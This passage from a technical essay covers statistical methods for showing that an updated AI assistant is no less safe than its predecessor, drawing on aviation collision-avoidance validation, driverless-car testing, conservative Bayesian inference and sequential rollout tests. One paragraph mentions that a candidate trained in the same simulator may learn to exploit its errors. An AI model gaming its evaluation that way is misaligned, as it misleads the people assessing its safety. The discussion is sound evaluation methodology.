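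Some of those criteria were weaker than a non-inferiority test. Under the guidance, "no significant difference" was enough for near collisions that a system causes or fails to prevent. EUROCONTROL described its approach as looking for statistically significant worsening, and acknowledged that finding none would not prove that safety had not worsened. This is less dangerous in a simulator than in a small trial because it is easy to run more encounters, but a margin and an upper bound would have made the conclusion clearer.

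### What records of real flights added

The main simulations assumed that pilots start following instructions after five seconds, with a standard acceleration. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 real instructions in European radar records and found that pilots often did not follow them correctly. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski) found that, by a strict standard, pilots followed only 38% of instructions. Their later report adds a more lenient method that allows for reaction time and the limits on how fast an aircraft can change direction.

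Londner and Moss, in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, warn that treating all encounters alike can understate the risk in those where pilots are least likely to respond. Treating them alike can also change which system looks better. EUROCONTROL found that when one of two pilots ignored the instruction, the risk ratio was 3.9% with TCAS II and 2.1% with ACAS Xa. If those figures hold in the altitude band where ACAS Xa did worse, and one pilot fails to respond in 10% of encounters, ACAS Xa's rate there would be 13% below TCAS II's instead of 28% above it.

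Simulation also tested some parts of the system much more thoroughly than others. EUROCONTROL used billions of simulated flight hours to test the logic that chooses an instruction, but engineers had tested the part that tracks other aircraft on only tens of thousands of hours of flight data. Two recent tracking faults in TCAS II equipment had appeared despite careful validation and took more than a year to detect and correct. EUROCONTROL therefore recommended monitoring ACAS Xa throughout its operational life.

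*Opinion No 03/2024* (2024), from the EU's aviation safety regulator, EASA, proposed letting airlines use ACAS Xa voluntarily, and EUROCONTROL's guide to these systems now describes it as approved for European airspace. The precedent is encouraging for AI developers, but collision avoidance is unusually well suited to simulation. Aircraft obey known physics, each encounter lasts about a minute, and the system has a short list of possible instructions, while conversations with an AI assistant have none of these advantages.

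### Accelerated tests of driverless cars

Driving is harder to simulate because many other road users can react to the car. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres when a crash was possible, then reweighted the results to reflect how often those manoeuvres occur in natural driving. They reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also tried it with a real automated car, which responded to simulated traffic on highway and urban test tracks.

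Restricting the changes to critical moments matters because the weights multiply. Suppose another driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in at a given moment, and the simulator raises this to 1 in 10. A cut-in then has a weight of 0.001, and each moment without one has a weight of 1.11. If the simulator does this at 100 successive moments, a run in which nobody cuts in has a weight of about 37,000, so a handful of such runs could dominate the estimate.

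If the reported factors applied to Waymo's serious crashes, a margin of 1.5 would require between 86,000 and 8.6 million miles per version instead of 8.6 billion. But the weights can only restore the frequencies in the traffic model. Waymo's August 2025 software passed stopped school buses. However much it sped up testing, a simulator would have revealed this only if it included school buses with flashing lights and stop arms.

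### Checking a simulator used to compare versions

As with replay, a simulator's errors cancel out of the ratio only if they distort both versions' rates by the same factor. If a simulator makes wet roads less dangerous than they are, and the update changes how the car brakes on them, the simulator may understate one version's crash rate by a larger factor than the other's.

Validation studies of aircraft collision avoidance systems have usually allowed for small altimeter errors by simulating each encounter without them and adjusting the final vertical distance afterwards. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023) compared this shortcut with simulations that included the errors from the start. The shortcut misses that a small error can trigger a different instruction and send the aircraft on a completely different path. In encounters with turns but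 steady vertical speeds, the shortcut gave a near-collision probability 5.3% too low for TCAS II and 38.8% too low for ACAS Xa.

Errors of that size multiply the ratio between the systems by 0.65, so a new system that was really 50% worse than the old one would appear 3% better. The study used a development version of ACAS Xa and artificial encounters at a single altitude, so it does not overturn EUROCONTROL's overall result. But it shows that a comparison can be unfair even when both systems are run through the same simulator.

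One possible explanation in the study is that the designers of ACAS Xa had adjusted it using results from the same shortcut. An AI developer could make this mistake by training and testing a candidate in the same simulator. The candidate may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors, which the predecessor had no chance to do. Using a separately built simulator for the final test would reduce this risk, though two simulators can share wrong assumptions.

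Validating a simulation takes more than making its cases look realistic. EUROCONTROL had experts check its encounters, compared them with real ones and had two outside organisations analyse samples in their own simulators. We can also make a rough check from published counts. On recorded flight paths, simulated TCAS II issued 1,624 instructions in 12 million flight hours, or about 135 per million hours. Michalski and Drozdowski's radar records contain 1,256 initial instructions in just over nine million hours, or slightly under 140 per million. The two sets of records differ, so the close agreement may be partly luck. It also validates only the frequency of instructions, not the risk of collision.

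A comparison between versions depends more on how well the simulator predicts the ratio of their event rates. To check this, the developer can simulate several past updates and compare the predicted changes in fairly common events, such as hard braking or wrong doses, with the changes that followed release. Checking predictions of the rare harm this way would require observing as many real harms as a direct test, so some doubt always remains.

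The developer can also vary each doubtful assumption and recalculate the ratio. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in their templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, call reasons to doubt a claim *defeaters* and show how to record them alongside the evidence. Here the most important defeaters are reasons why the simulator might treat the two versions differently. The claim is much stronger if the ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.1 under every plausible model of user behaviour than if one model gives 0.8 and another 1.8, a disagreement that running more simulations won't resolve.

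### Finding failures and measuring how often they occur

Testers who search for failures choose each new test based on earlier results. If they find 20 failures in the predecessor and 30 in the candidate, the ratio of 1.5 doesn't estimate the ratio of the two systems' failure rates in real use. They may have searched the candidate more skilfully, or 25 of its 30 failures may be variations on a single weakness. Testers can't calculate the weights unless they know how likely the search was to select each case and how often that case occurs in real use.

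A search is still useful because one serious failure can stop a release. After two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, investigators found that TCAS II version 7.0 performed very poorly when two aircraft were climbing or descending together and one pilot did not respond. EUROCONTROL built a model that generates only such encounters, which makes it a demanding test of any new system. To calculate how much these encounters add to the overall rate of near collisions, evaluators have to multiply the share that end in a near collision by how often the encounters occur.

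The two kinds of testing work well in sequence. The developer can search for failures, use them to define risky groups, and then draw fresh cases from those groups with known probabilities. If it reuses the cases the search selected because they failed, it will overestimate the failure rate. A search based on the predecessor's weaknesses will also tend to make the candidate look better than it is, as OpenAI's difficult prompts did.

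Simulated conversations can't simply count as extra real ones. Suppose the assistant has been through 200,000 real conversations and 3 million simulated ones without causing harm. Pooling them would give an upper bound on the harm rate of about 1 in a million, but the real conversations alone support a bound of only 1.5 in 100,000. The lower figure holds only if the simulator includes every important way the assistant can cause harm, each as often as it would occur in real use.

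EUROCONTROL's 30 billion simulated flight hours are based on 12 million recorded ones, and only 22,876 encounters in those records were close enough to contribute to its safety model. By the rule of three, a kind of encounter that never appeared in the records could still occur as often as once every 4 million flight hours, or 7,500 times in 30 billion. Running more simulations makes the result more precise for the encounters in the model, but doesn't account for kinds of encounter that the radar never recorded.

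A developer can use simulation to support a claim such as "the new system's rate of serious harm is less than 1.5 times its predecessor's, if users behave as they did last quarter and the simulator distorts both versions equally." The developer should report the amount of simulated and real use separately, give the range of ratios under other plausible assumptions, and name the kinds of use that the simulator leaves out.

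## Using the predecessor's record in a Bayesian argument

Replay and simulation produce evidence about the candidate, but a developer also has evidence about the predecessor, often from millions of conversations. If the two versions are similar, that record is evidence about the candidate too. Bayesian statistics lets the developer use it through a *prior*, a probability distribution for the candidate's harm rate chosen before the new data arrive. The result depends heavily on how similar the developer assumes the two versions are, and a short test of the candidate can do little to correct a wrong assumption.

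### Borrowing the whole record

Suppose the predecessor caused 20 harms in 2 million conversations and the candidate has caused none in 100,000. For counts that follow the Poisson model, the most convenient prior for the harm rate $\lambda$ is a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

$$\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}.$$

If a version then causes $x$ harms in $t$ conversations, Bayes' theorem gives another gamma distribution, with $a+x$ in place of $a$ and $b+t$ in place of $b$. So $a$ works like a number of harms already seen, and $b$ like the number of conversations in which they occurred.

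A developer that borrows the whole record sets $a$ to 20 and $b$ to 2 million for the candidate. The probability that the candidate's rate is below 1.5 per 100,000 is then 0.978 before the candidate has handled any conversations. The 100,000 harm-free conversations raise it only to 0.988.

Full borrowing assumes that the two versions have the same harm rate, which is more than the developer is trying to show. It also makes the conclusion hard to overturn. If the developer releases the candidate whenever this probability is above 0.975, the candidate could cause one harm in its 100,000 conversations and still pass. Under this rule, a candidate with twice the predecessor's rate would pass 41% of the time, and one exactly at the margin would pass 56% of the time. An ordinary non-inferiority test would pass a candidate at the margin at most 2.5% of the time.

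### Discounting the old data

A *power prior* gives the old data less weight by raising their likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.1, 20 harms in 2 million conversations count as 2 harms in 200,000. The probability that the candidate's rate is below 1.5 per 100,000 becomes:

| Candidate's result | Old data at full weight | Old data at 10% weight |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet tested | 0.98 | 0.80 |
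| No harms in 100,000 conversations | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 4 harms in 100,000 conversations | 0.93 | 0.30 |

The most important row is the last, where the candidate has four harms in 100,000 conversations, four times the predecessor's rate. It would fail the 0.975 rule with either prior, but giving the old data full weight still leaves a 93% probability that it is within the margin. One predecessor's record can't justify a weight of 10% over 3% or 40%, because the right weight depends on how much harm rates usually change between releases, which a single record doesn't show.

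*Hierarchical models* use data from many releases to estimate how much weight the predecessor's record should get. They treat each release's harm rate as a draw from a common distribution and estimate how widely the rates vary. The closer together past rates were, the more weight the record gets. For example, suppose the predecessor's rate is known and the logarithm of the ratio between successive releases' rates has a normal distribution with mean zero. If the standard deviation is 0.2, there is a 98% chance that the next release's rate is at most 1.5 times the predecessor's. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the chance is 79%.

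Assessors in the nuclear industry have used models of this kind. Littlewood and colleagues object that the assessor still has to specify a prior for how the rates vary, which is harder than specifying one for a single system. The systems also have to be similar enough to belong in the same model, which is hard to show for software.

Drug companies face the same choices. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) asks companies that borrow data to fix the prior in advance, justify the relevance of the old data, and simulate what would happen if the new data conflicted with them. The usual 2.5% limit on false positives may not suit such trials. A company can instead agree with the FDA to judge the trial by the posterior probability, but then the prior has to reflect the outside evidence accurately.

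The guidance does not cover AI, and the borrowed data in its examples are a closer match to the new trial than a predecessor's record is to an updated AI system. In the trial that supported Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, the company borrowed from an earlier trial of the same product. The other examples borrow results for the same drug in other patients, or for the treatment it is compared with. An AI developer could safely borrow for the comparison in the same way, using old records to estimate the predecessor's own harm rate, provided that rate has been stable. Using those records as a prior for the candidate, however, means borrowing from a different product.

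A Bayesian analysis that ignores the old record still needs a prior. Two standard priors meant to express ignorance are the uniform and the Jeffreys. After 100,000 harm-free conversations, the uniform prior gives a 78% probability that the candidate's harm rate is below 1.5 per 100,000 conversations, and the Jeffreys prior gives 92%. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that such priors can be dangerously optimistic when a test produces few or no failures.

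### Taking the worst prior that fits the evidence

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only what the evidence justifies, such as "I am 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses". Many priors fit that statement, and instead of having the assessor choose one, the method finds the prior that gives the worst result for the claim.

Littlewood and colleagues applied this to replacing one system, A, with another, B. They write $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the unknown probabilities that each fails on a single use, and express the belief that the new system is not worse than the old one as

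$$P(p_B \le p_A) = c.$$

The simplest case is a known $p_A$. With probability $c$, the new system is no worse, and the worst value this allows is $p_A$ itself. With probability $1-c$, the new system is worse, and nothing rules out its failing every time. The expected failure probability is therefore at most

$$c\,p_A + (1-c).$$

If the predecessor fails once in 100,000 conversations and $c = 0.9$, this bound is about 1 in 10. It is this high because the assessor has not said how bad the new assistant might be in the 10% of cases in which it is worse.

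Usually the assessor has only a confidence bound for the old system. For example, the assessor may be 99% confident that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and 90% confident ($c = 0.9$) that the new system is no worse. The first belief could be false with probability 0.01 and the second with probability 0.1, so both are true with probability at least 0.89. If both are true, the new system fails at most once in 1,000 uses. Otherwise it could fail on every use, so the worst-case expected failure probability is $0.89 \times 0.001 + 0.11 \times 1$, or about 0.11.

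Testing quickly rules out the most extreme possibilities, since a system that always fails can't pass even one test. After $n$ tests without a failure, the worst prior puts the doubtful 0.11 at a failure probability $z$ that is high enough to raise the average but low enough for the system to have plausibly passed. With $M = 0.89$ and $p = 0.001$, the bound is the largest value, over all $z$ above $p$, of

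$$\frac{M\,p(1-p)^n + (1-M)\,z(1-z)^n}{M(1-p)^n + (1-M)(1-z)^n}.$$

For 1,000 tests, the worst $z$ is about 0.002. A system that bad would pass all the tests 14% of the time, compared with 37% for one that fails once in 1,000 uses. The bound falls to 0.00104. Littlewood and colleagues' formulas give these worst-case values:

| Confidence that the new system is no worse, $c$ | Before testing | After 10 failure-free tests | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
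|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.111 | 0.00513 | 0.00104 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.021 | 0.00171 | 0.00101 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.00135 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

### Why the bound stops falling

The bound never falls below 0.001, however many tests the new system passes. The assessor said that the old system fails *at most* once in 1,000 uses and that the new one is *at most* as bad. Both statements are true if each system fails exactly once in 1,000 uses. The statements don't require giving any probability to a lower rate, so the worst prior gives it none, and no amount of testing can change that.

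This can make the method useless for an AI update. The predecessor's record of 20 harms in 2 million conversations lets the developer be 99% confident that its rate is below about 1.6 per 100,000. The candidate's worst-case expected rate then cannot fall below 1.6, but the developer needs to show that it is below 1.5.

An assessor can remove the floor by justifying some degree of belief that the old system is perfect, meaning that it never fails. If the assessor in the example gives this a 50% probability and is 90% confident that the new system is no worse, then both are perfect with probability at least 0.4. Failure-free testing raises that probability, so the bound falls to 0.000037 after 10,000 failure-free tests and continues towards zero.

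It is reasonable to believe that some simple, thoroughly analysed nuclear protection software is perfect, but not that an assistant is perfect when it has already caused 20 harms. A developer might still believe that the assistant will never fail in one narrow way, such as by sending a bank transfer, if conventional software blocks it from the payment system.

The assessor can also give a full probability distribution for the old system's failure probability, including values below the upper bound. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, this probability has a mean of about 0.001 and a 10% chance of being below 0.000105. With $c = 0.9$, the bound falls to 0.000135 after 100,000 failure-free tests. It now cannot fall below 0.000105, however many tests the new system passes, because the worst prior puts the 10% doubt about improvement exactly where the old system's failure probability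 is lowest.

### When certain improvement still leaves an optimistic prior

Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's distribution as the new system's prior is cautious only before testing begins, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse.

Passing tests makes very high failure rates much less plausible, but the danger is that mediocre ones remain plausible. Suppose the new system is certain to be no worse than the old one. It might have improved just enough to have a fair chance of passing the tests if the old system was very unreliable, and not improved at all if the old system was very reliable. After testing, a prior that combines these possibilities leaves more probability on mediocre failure rates than the old system's distribution would, because that distribution puts some of its probability on the very high rates that testing soon eliminates.

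The difference can be large. In another of their examples, the average failure probability is again about 0.001 and $c$ is 1. After 100,000 failure-free tests, the worst-case expected failure probability is 0.000026. Using the old distribution as the prior gives about 0.000009, about a third of the worst-case value.

The same reasoning gives a bound for the assistant. Take the gamma distribution from the predecessor's 20 harms as the developer's belief about the old rate, and find the lowest probability, for each value of $c$, that the candidate's rate is below 1.5 per 100,000:

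| Assumption | Before testing | After 100,000 harm-free conversations |
|---|---|---|
| $c = 0.5$ | 47.8% | 56.5% |
| $c = 0.9$ | 87.8% | 92.2% |
| $c = 0.99$ | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| $c = 1$ | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| Full borrowing | 97.8% | 98.8% |

After testing, full borrowing gives slightly more confidence than the developer could guarantee even if it were certain of improvement. A developer that is only 90% sure its update is no worse ($c = 0.9$) would need about 195,000 harm-free conversations to reach 95% confidence. The rule of three requires 200,000 for a 95% upper bound of 1.5 per 100,000, without using the predecessor's record. The two kinds of confidence mean different things, but this developer evidently gains little from the old record under this method.

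### Evidence that an update is an improvement

The value of $c$ therefore needs justification. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes several kinds of evidence that could justify it.

If engineers fix a known bug and change nothing else, the new system will probably fail less often. The main doubt is whether the fix introduced another bug. The assessor can estimate how likely that is from how often similar fixes have made similar systems less reliable.

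The argument is stronger when the new system is the old one with an independent safety monitor added. If the monitor can only trigger a safe action, such as shutting down a reactor, the new system can fail unsafely only in situations where the old one would also have failed. Its probability of failing unsafely therefore can't be higher than the old system's, whatever that was. Some doubt remains because, in rare cases, adding a safety device has made a system more dangerous.

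A harsher test environment supports a similar argument about a single version. If $q_i$ is the chance of failure on inputs of type $i$, and $t_i$ is the share of inputs of that type, the overall failure probability is $\sum_i t_i q_i$. Making the dangerous types more common in testing raises this sum. For example, if the assistant fails in 1 of 1,000 conversations about medication and never elsewhere, raising medication from 1% to 20% of conversations raises its failure rate from 1 to 20 per 100,000. An upper bound from the harsh test is therefore also an upper bound for real use. The developer has to know which types are dangerous and keep the inputs within each type realistic, but doesn't need the exact weights that importance sampling requires.

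Evidence of a better development process is weaker. It supports a belief about what the process usually produces, but the new system could be unusually bad for its process, or the old one unusually good for its own.

The form of the belief also matters. An assessor might be 95% confident overall that B is no worse than A, or 95% confident of this however good A turns out to be. The second belief is stronger, because beating a nearly perfect system is harder than beating a poor one. Salako and colleagues warn against choosing whichever form gives the most favourable result.

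Salako and colleagues also found that a longer record for the old system can eventually reduce confidence in the new one. In examples with 95% confidence in improvement, confidence in the new system was highest when the old system had between 460 and 530 million failure-free runs, depending on the form of the belief. Beyond that, the record increasingly supports the possibility that the old system is superb and the new one just misses its target. They agree that most people would reject such a belief, but say the assessor must find evidence against it. An absurd worst case may mean that the assessor left out something they know or made a mistake in stating their beliefs. It may also be close to a quite plausible case.

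### Driverless cars and the version that needs more miles

Zhao and colleagues used the method to reanalyse RAND's figure of 275 million death-free miles for showing that driverless cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The requirement falls to 69 million miles if they start with a 90% belief that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers, but rises to 476 million if they start with a 10% belief.

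A short calculation shows where the saving comes from. The worst prior puts the 90% at one-hundredth of the human rate, $\epsilon$, and the other 10% at the human rate itself, $p$ (strictly, just above it). The odds in favour of the safer rate start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Each death-free mile multiplies them by about $e^{p-\epsilon}$, so the distance is

$$n = \frac{\ln(19/9)}{p-\epsilon} \approx 69 \text{ million miles}.$$

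The driving therefore only has to double the odds. Most of the confidence comes from the initial 90% belief, which the company would have to support with other evidence, such as verification of a simple backup system that can stop the car safely.

Suppose that version A has driven 69 million miles without a death and the company replaces it with version B. If the company is certain that B is no worse, B needs no further miles. If it is 99% confident, B needs about 19 million. If it is 80% confident, B needs about 170 million, far more than A needed.

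This happens because version A's record can't reduce the 20% doubt about B. In the worst case that doubt allows, A is almost perfect and B is only as safe as a human driver. A would have a clean record in that case too, so only B's own miles can provide evidence against it. The company's 90% belief that the system is at least 100 times safer than human drivers was also about A. Combined with 80% confidence that B improves on A, it guarantees only 70% confidence that B is that safe.

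A fairer comparison is with a new car that starts with that 70% belief and has no predecessor. It would need about 194 million miles, so A's record reduces the requirement by only 24 million. If the company had independent evidence for a 90% belief about B, it could assess B separately and would need only 69 million miles. Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing the results with and without the old record rather than discarding it.

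### What happens after a failure

The figures so far are for a new version that never fails in testing. With a real AI assistant, some harms are likely in any test long enough to be useful, and they can greatly change the results of conservative Bayesian inference.

In Zhao and colleagues' example with 43 deaths, showing that the cars' death rate is at least 20% below the human rate takes about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion by RAND's method. The belief that the cars are at least 100 times safer is consistent with their being almost perfect, so the worst prior gives that possibility a 90% probability. Forty-three deaths would be nearly impossible if the cars were almost perfect, so the deaths are strong evidence for the other 10%, in which they are less safe.

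In the assistant example, a single harm would reduce the worst-case confidence to zero. The belief that the candidate is no worse than its predecessor allows its harm rate to be zero in every case where the claim is true, and one harm rules out all of those cases. The developer can prevent this if it can also justify the belief that the candidate's rate is at least 0.5 per 100,000. With $c = 0.9$, the worst-case confidence after one harm in 100,000 conversations is then 87%.

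Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general formula for the worst-case chance that software will handle its next $m$ uses without failing, after any number of past successes and failures. As the assessor specifies the prior in finer detail, the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian analysis. Their main theorem covers a single system. Successive AI assistants will usually both have failed, and in 2021 Salako and colleagues still listed applying the method to two such versions as future work.

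### Do retrained neural networks qualify?

Retraining a neural network is seldom like fixing a bug, where a programmer can change a few lines and check what depends on them. Retraining can change weights throughout the network, so training an assistant to recommend safer drug doses might also change how it responds to someone in crisis. Negative flips, in which an update breaks answers that the old version got right, show that such side effects occur.

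The monitor argument works only if the old system remains unchanged inside the new one. A developer that adds a filter to its existing assistant can use this argument, as long as the filter can only block harmful answers and blocking an answer doesn't itself count as a harm. The argument doesn't work for a new model released behind the old filter, because the new model may produce harmful answers that the filter wasn't designed to catch. Zhao and colleagues raise the same problem for driverless cars, where changes to the learned driving software also change the failures the backup system has to handle.

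They describe a sound argument that every update makes such a system safer as "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible". Restricting how the system is trained might help, and so might testing each version in simulators and against libraries of past failures. Such evidence could support a high value of $c$ for particular kinds of harm. There seems to be little basis for a value near 1 across all serious harms when a large model is retrained on new data.

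### Estimating $c$ from past releases

A developer could try to estimate $c$ by counting how many of its past updates turned out to be no worse than the versions they replaced. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on this belief. For bug fixes they suggest 0.5 as a cautious value, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. The table for the assistant shows that this value supports only a weak claim.

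Higher values require a long history of updates. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of updates are no worse than their predecessors, a developer needs 29 comparable updates in a row that were no worse. Showing this for at least 99% takes 299 such updates. Few AI developers have released that many comparable versions.

It is also hard to tell whether a past update was worse when the harm is rare. Suppose every update reduces the harm rate by 20%, from 1 to 0.8 per 100,000 conversations, and the developer observes 2 million conversations with each version. The developer will still see more harms with the new version than with the old one about 23% of the time. Estimating $c$ by counting the updates that appeared no worse would therefore give about 0.77, although every update was an improvement. A hierarchical model can allow for this noise, but its estimate will remain uncertain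 unless the developer has many releases or a more frequent surrogate outcome. The developer should also include updates that it withdrew or fixed soon after release, because leaving them out would make its record look too good.

### Objections and replies

Since $c$ is hard to estimate, critics can reasonably call it subjective. But an informal claim that an update is "basically the same model" also relies on an unstated judgement about $c$. Littlewood and colleagues suggest working backwards from a more optimistic argument to find how much confidence in improvement it would need. Reviewers can then ask whether the developer has evidence to support that much confidence.

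Another objection is that the results are often too cautious to use. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples with $c = 0.9$, the method needs 100,000 failure-free tests to justify a claim that a standard calculation supports at 99% confidence with about 40,000. They accept that assessors may sometimes have to use less conservative models, and see their own as a way to check how optimistic those models are. A disappointing result can also show which evidence is missing, which seems the most practical use of the method for an AI developer at present.

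The worst prior also depends on the question, so a developer can't reuse one "pessimistic" prior for every claim. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for a system's average failure rate can produce an optimistic estimate of the chance that its rate is below a limit, and vice versa.

The most serious objection is that tests may not be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt independence without rejecting it. In their main example, the assessor gives a 5% probability to positively correlated tests, in which successes tend to follow successes, and 5% to negatively correlated ones. As failure-free tests accumulate, worst-case confidence in the software rises almost as it would with independent tests, then peaks and falls towards zero. The doubt about positive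 correlation causes the fall, and the doubt about negative correlation has no noticeable effect.

A very long run without recorded harm can reduce confidence in a system's safety, because it may mean that the testing is faulty. Suppose a reviewer expects about 1 harm per 100,000 conversations but thinks there is a 5% chance that the harm detector isn't working. After 100,000 conversations with no recorded harm, the chance that the detector is broken rises to about one in eight. After a million, it is 99.9%. If every test is too easy, or the tests are variations on the same few cases, the effect would be similar.

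Salako and Zhao recommend running the analysis both with and without the independence assumption. If the results are close, the assumption has little effect at that length of test. If they differ, the developer has to look for the cause before running more tests of the same kind. If the developer suspects the detector, it can mix known harmful conversations into the test and see how many the detector catches.

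## Testing during rollout and across successive releases

Replay, simulation and the predecessor's record all leave some doubt about how a candidate will behave with real users, so developers often release it to a small share of them first. Software engineers call this a *canary release*. If the candidate causes more harm than its predecessor, the developer can withdraw it before most people have used it. This can work within days for a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, but an increase in much rarer harms takes too long to detect.

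### Random assignment

Comparing harms before and after a release is unreliable because, as OpenAI's replay study showed, rates can change for reasons other than the release. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which searches health records for side effects of vaccines, had this problem when it tested its methods on two whooping cough vaccines. Its researchers expected more seizures after the older vaccine, but the newer one looked worse. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* explains that recorded seizures had risen over time, most likely because clinics had improved their data collection. An AI developer could be misled in the same way if it added a "report a problem" button in the week of a release.

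Random assignment allows a fair comparison between the old and new versions during a rollout. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix randomly assigns a small share of users to either the new version or a copy of the old one. Both groups use the product in the same weeks, so a holiday, a news story or a better harm detector affects both. Because assignment is random, the groups also contain similar people.

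For an AI assistant, the developer should assign users rather than conversations to versions, because one conversation can affect the next. It should count each harm under the version the user was assigned, even if the user later switches. Otherwise, users who return to the old version after a bad experience with the candidate could make the old version look more dangerous.

A small release can still miss serious harms, because attackers may not bother to look for ways around a new assistant's safeguards until millions of people use it.

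### Why daily checks cause false alarms

If two versions are equally safe, a single test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If a developer runs the test ten times as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. The chance would be 40% for ten separate experiments, but it is lower here because each test reuses the data from earlier ones.

Constant checking makes false alarms much more common with standard tests. Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 experiments with no difference between the versions and ran a test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the experiments. The team's own test, designed for continuous use, raised none.

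Checking the results repeatedly also weakens a non-inferiority test. A developer that checks every day and declares success the first time the upper bound falls below 1.5 gives a bad candidate many chances to pass.

### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that allows a decision after every observation. It compares two hypotheses, here that the candidate's harm rate equals the predecessor's and that it is $r$ times as high. If the candidate has caused $k$ harms in an amount of use in which the predecessor would be expected to cause $\mu$, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

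$$L = k\ln r - (r-1)\mu.$$

In a test for a doubling, each harm adds 0.69 to $L$, and each unit of $\mu$ subtracts 1. The developer withdraws the candidate if $L$ rises to $\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$ and stops testing for a doubling if $L$ falls to $\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$. With a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ of 5% and a power $1-\beta$ of 80%, these limits are 2.77 and −1.56.

Suppose the candidate receives 100,000 conversations a day and has doubled the harm rate to 2 in 100,000. On average, the predecessor would cause 1 harm a day and the candidate causes 2, so $L$ rises by an average of $2 \times 0.693 - 1 = 0.386$ a day. When the test stops, $L$ averages about $0.8 \times 2.77 - 0.2 \times 1.56 = 1.91$. The test therefore takes an average of about $1.91 / 0.386 = 4.9$ days, during which the candidate causes about 10 harms.

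Wald's approximation is slightly optimistic because it assumes that $L$ stops exactly at a limit, but the last harm usually pushes $L$ past the upper limit. An exact calculation gives about 5.4 days and 11 harms. The test still wrongly clears the candidate in about a fifth of cases.

By the same approximation, the number of harms before a decision doesn't depend on how rare they are, but the waiting time does:

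| Predecessor's harm rate | Candidate's conversations per day | Average time to a decision if the rate has doubled | Candidate's harms by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 4.9 days | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100,000 | 16 months | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 4.9 days | 10 |

A small release offers no timely protection against a doubling of the rarer harm, because the developer would probably have replaced the candidate long before the test ended. Pausing after a single harm doesn't solve the problem either. In a month at 100,000 conversations a day, a candidate with double the predecessor's rate has only a 45% chance of causing any harm, compared with 26% for one as safe as the predecessor. The rule is still worthwhile for catastrophic faults, because a candidate with 20 times the predecessor's rate would almost certainly trigger a pause.

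These calculations treat the predecessor's rate as known. If the developer estimates it from a random group of the same size, the test for the more common harm takes about 11 days and the candidate causes 22 harms. If the predecessor instead gets 95% of the traffic and the candidate gets 5%, still 100,000 conversations a day, the test takes 5.3 days, almost as fast as with a known rate.

Passing this test doesn't establish non-inferiority. The test only checks whether the data fit the predecessor's harm rate better than double that rate, so a candidate with a harm rate 44% above the predecessor's would pass about two-thirds of the time.

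### Tests for an increase of unknown size

Wald's test requires the developer to choose the size of the increase in advance. Researchers at the Vaccine Safety Datalink developed MaxSPRT, the maximised sequential probability ratio test, which uses whatever increase fits the data best. If $\mu$ harms are expected and $c$ occur, the best-fitting ratio is $c/\mu$. When $c$ is greater than $\mu$, the log likelihood ratio is

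$$L_{\max} = c\ln\frac{c}{\mu} - (c-\mu),$$

and otherwise it is zero. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, researchers calculate the alarm threshold before monitoring begins, taking account of the planned number of looks and the amount of data expected at each.

For continuous monitoring that ends when the predecessor would have caused 10 harms, the 5% threshold is about 3.47. After five days of the running example, the test statistic would be 2.67 if the candidate had caused 11 harms and 3.51 if it had caused 12, so the twelfth harm would trigger the alarm.

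*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial of MaxSPRT on six years of records from about eight million insured people. The method detected the known harm for four of five drugs and raised no alarm for two drugs included as harmless controls. But the basic Poisson version assumes the expected rate is known exactly, so it needs a stable record or a large comparison group.

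A *confidence sequence* gives more information than an alarm. It is a series of confidence intervals, one for each moment, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The developer can therefore check the results at any time and stop for any reason without weakening this guarantee.

Lindon and Malek's *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) shows how to do this for two groups. If the versions are equally safe and have equal use, each new harm is equally likely to come from either, whatever the time of day or season. After $a$ harms from the candidate and $b$ from the predecessor, with $n = a+b$, one simple version of their test calculates

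$$E = \frac{2^n\,a!\,b!}{(n+1)!}.$$

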